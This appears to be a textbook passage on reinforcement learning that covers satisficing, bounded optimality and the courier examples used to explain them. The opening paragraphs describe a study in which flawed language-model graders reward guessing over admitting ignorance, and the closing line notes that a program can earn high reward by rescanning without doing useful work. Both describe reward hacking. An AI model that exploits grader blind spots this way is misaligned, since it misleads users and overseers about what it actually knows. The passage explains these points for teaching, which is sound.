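Graders that are language models create a less visible version of the problem. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) measures it by training two small models to answer factual questions or admit that they don't know. An answer earns a reward of 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earns 0.5. The graders range from an answer key to models of similar size that see no reference answer. After training, the researchers recalculate the reward on new questions using the true answers.

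Suppose that, under this design, a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 30% of the time, but the grader accepts 70% of its answers. Guessing then earns an average reward of 0.7 and admitting ignorance earns 0.5, so training favours guessing. If the grader were always right, switching from admitting ignorance to guessing would lower the model's average score on these questions from 0.5 to 0.3.

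### Rationality under limits

Agents can rarely compute an optimal policy, so one might ask for a standard that accounts for their limits. Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people and animals satisfice, accepting the first option that meets a set level.

Suppose a courier arrives in a new town with a great many routes. The daily reward of each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the courier finds out only by spending a day on it. It keeps trying new routes until one meets its level, and then uses that route for ever. With γ = 0.9, the level affects its expected return as follows:

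| Level for accepting a route | Expected return |
|---|---|
| 0 (keep the first route) | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.76 | 7.6 |
| 0.99 | 5.4 |

A courier that insists on something close to the best route does hardly better than one that takes whatever comes first. The optimal policy in this problem is to satisfice with a level of about 0.76, which fits the critics' view that satisficing is optimisation that takes the effort of searching into account. But finding that level requires solving an equation based on the distribution of rewards, which a newcomer might not know. Simon argued that a rough level is often good enough, and here a level of 0.5 gives more than 90% of the maximum.

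Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made the agent's limits part of the definition in 1995. For a machine M and an environment E, a program is bounded optimal if it has the highest expected value of all the programs that M can run:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), where l ranges over the programs for M.

The value depends on the machine's speed, so a good decision that comes too late adds little to it. The definition applies to the program as a whole and doesn't require each decision to be the best possible.

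Suppose a courier's computer needs one time step for each sweep of value iteration, and the courier waits at the depot while it calculates. The courier needs four sweeps to prove that its policy is optimal, and then follows that policy. Its return is 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. A courier that walks without calculating gets 9. On a computer 16 times as fast, the wait is a quarter of a step and the planner gets about 9.7. But a program with the single instruction to take the road and return gets 10 on either machine, and is the bounded optimal program. It contains no reward table and calculates nothing, so a program can be the best possible, as measured by return, without aiming at return.

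By definition, an agent never has to do more than its machine allows, so in that sense there is no gap between the maximum and what is achievable. A best program always exists if the machine's memory is finite and the programs are compared from a fixed distribution of starting states, because a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs.

Somebody still has to find the best program, and a memory of just 1,000 bits can hold about 10³⁰¹ programs. The courier's short program is easy to write only because its designer has already solved the MDP. If the agent itself had to look for the best program, the search would use up the time the program was supposed to save, and deciding how long to search would raise the same problem. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, the program does at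 least as well in all sufficiently hard cases as the best program does on the original machine.

Bounded optimality moves much of the difficulty from the agent to its designer or to the training process. This can help because a company can spend months of computing on a program that then has to decide within a second, and every decision the program makes benefits from that computation. Reinforcement learning is one way to search for such programs, but it is not generally guaranteed to find the best one.

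A bounded optimal program can still earn high reward without doing anything worthwhile. If the courier's reward counts scans, the bounded optimal program is a single instruction to rescan, which even the slowest machine can run.
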